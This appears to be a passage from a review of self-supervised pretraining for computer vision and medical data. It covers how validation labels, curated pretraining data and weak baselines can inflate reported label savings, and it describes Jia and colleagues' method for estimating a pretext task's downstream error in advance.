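Some experiments use more labels than they count. *Growing to See* (2026) trains its ImageNet probe with seven learning rates and reports the best accuracy on 50,000 labelled validation photographs. This does little harm, because the probe uses all the training labels and the chance error on 50,000 photographs is only about 0.2 points. But an experiment that trained on 1% of the labels and chose its settings this way would use about 5% in total. In 2018, Oliver and colleagues criticised semi-supervised experiments for relying on large validation sets.

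Methods that train on their own predictions may be especially affected. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) points out that the confidence threshold for accepting a prediction is hard to choose and the best value can change between rounds. Al-Masud and colleagues avoided much of the problem by shrinking the validation set along with the training set. Another solution is to choose settings without labels. In *LeJEPA*, the pretraining loss had a rank correlation of about 85% with downstream accuracy, and nearly 99% after a simple rescaling.

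The pretraining data can also contain information from labels. People built ImageNet by searching for photographs of particular classes and checking them, so a method that ignores the labels still benefits from that selection. *Representation Learning with Adaptive Superpixel Coding* (2025) notes that the image model DINOv2 benefited from curated data. The paper's own model learned from raw video frames and reached 82.1% on ImageNet, compared with 83.2% for DINOv2, so curation may not be essential, at least when the probe has plenty of labels. The clinical reports that Lewis and colleagues used for pretraining are closer to labels, since they often state a diagnosis.

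Weak baselines are probably the most important problem. Al-Masud and colleagues say that earlier ECG studies compared pretrained models with such baselines. Their own supervised network predicted clinical deterioration with an AUROC of 86.3%, up from 75.2% in earlier work. They attribute the improvement to training on several tasks at once, which requires no pretraining.

Most of the large savings come from adjusting the whole network, while most of the theorems concern a linear probe. Methods can rank differently under the two. On Newell and Deng's hardest images, a linear probe was 74.5% accurate with a method called AMDIM and 32.9% accurate with a method that predicts rotations. When they adjusted the whole network, predicting rotations saved more labels than AMDIM. Freezing part of the network helped only when there were about 100 to 250 labels. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in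 Medical Imaging* (2024) found that, with 1% of the labels, results varied more when the whole network was adjusted.

### Estimating the benefit in advance

Because the saving varies so much, it would be useful to predict it before paying for pretraining. Jia, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task*, propose a way to estimate how well a pretext task will work. They consider tasks that train a model to give the same prediction for two altered copies of an image, and they estimate three error rates:

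- u is the share of images for which the model still gives inconsistent predictions after training.
- v is the share of the remaining images whose label the alteration changes. Turning a 6 upside down, for example, makes it a 9.
- w is the share of the images still left that the model misclassifies anyway.

The estimated error on the downstream task is 1 − (1 − u)(1 − v)(1 − w). If the rates u, v and w are 10%, 20% and 30%, the estimate is about 50%.

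Estimating v and w exactly would require the true labels, so Jia and colleagues substituted the predictions of a classifier trained on five labelled images per class, and also used 50 unlabelled images per class. They tested the method on 115 pretext tasks, made from 11 kinds of alteration at different strengths. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the estimated and actual performance of self-supervised learning was 0.82. Leaving out u reduced it only to 0.81, while u alone gave 0.22. So how well a model can learn the pretext task is a poor predictor of how useful the task is.

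A correlation of 0.82 is high for 50 labels, but it may overstate how well the method can choose between good pretext tasks. Jia and colleagues report that most pretext tasks were either clearly helpful or clearly harmful, and separating those two groups is enough to produce a high correlation. Oberman suggests a related test that uses a small labelled sample to estimate how often augmentations link images from different classes. Both methods could rule out a bad pretext task with few labels, but neither directly estimates how many labels a good one would save.
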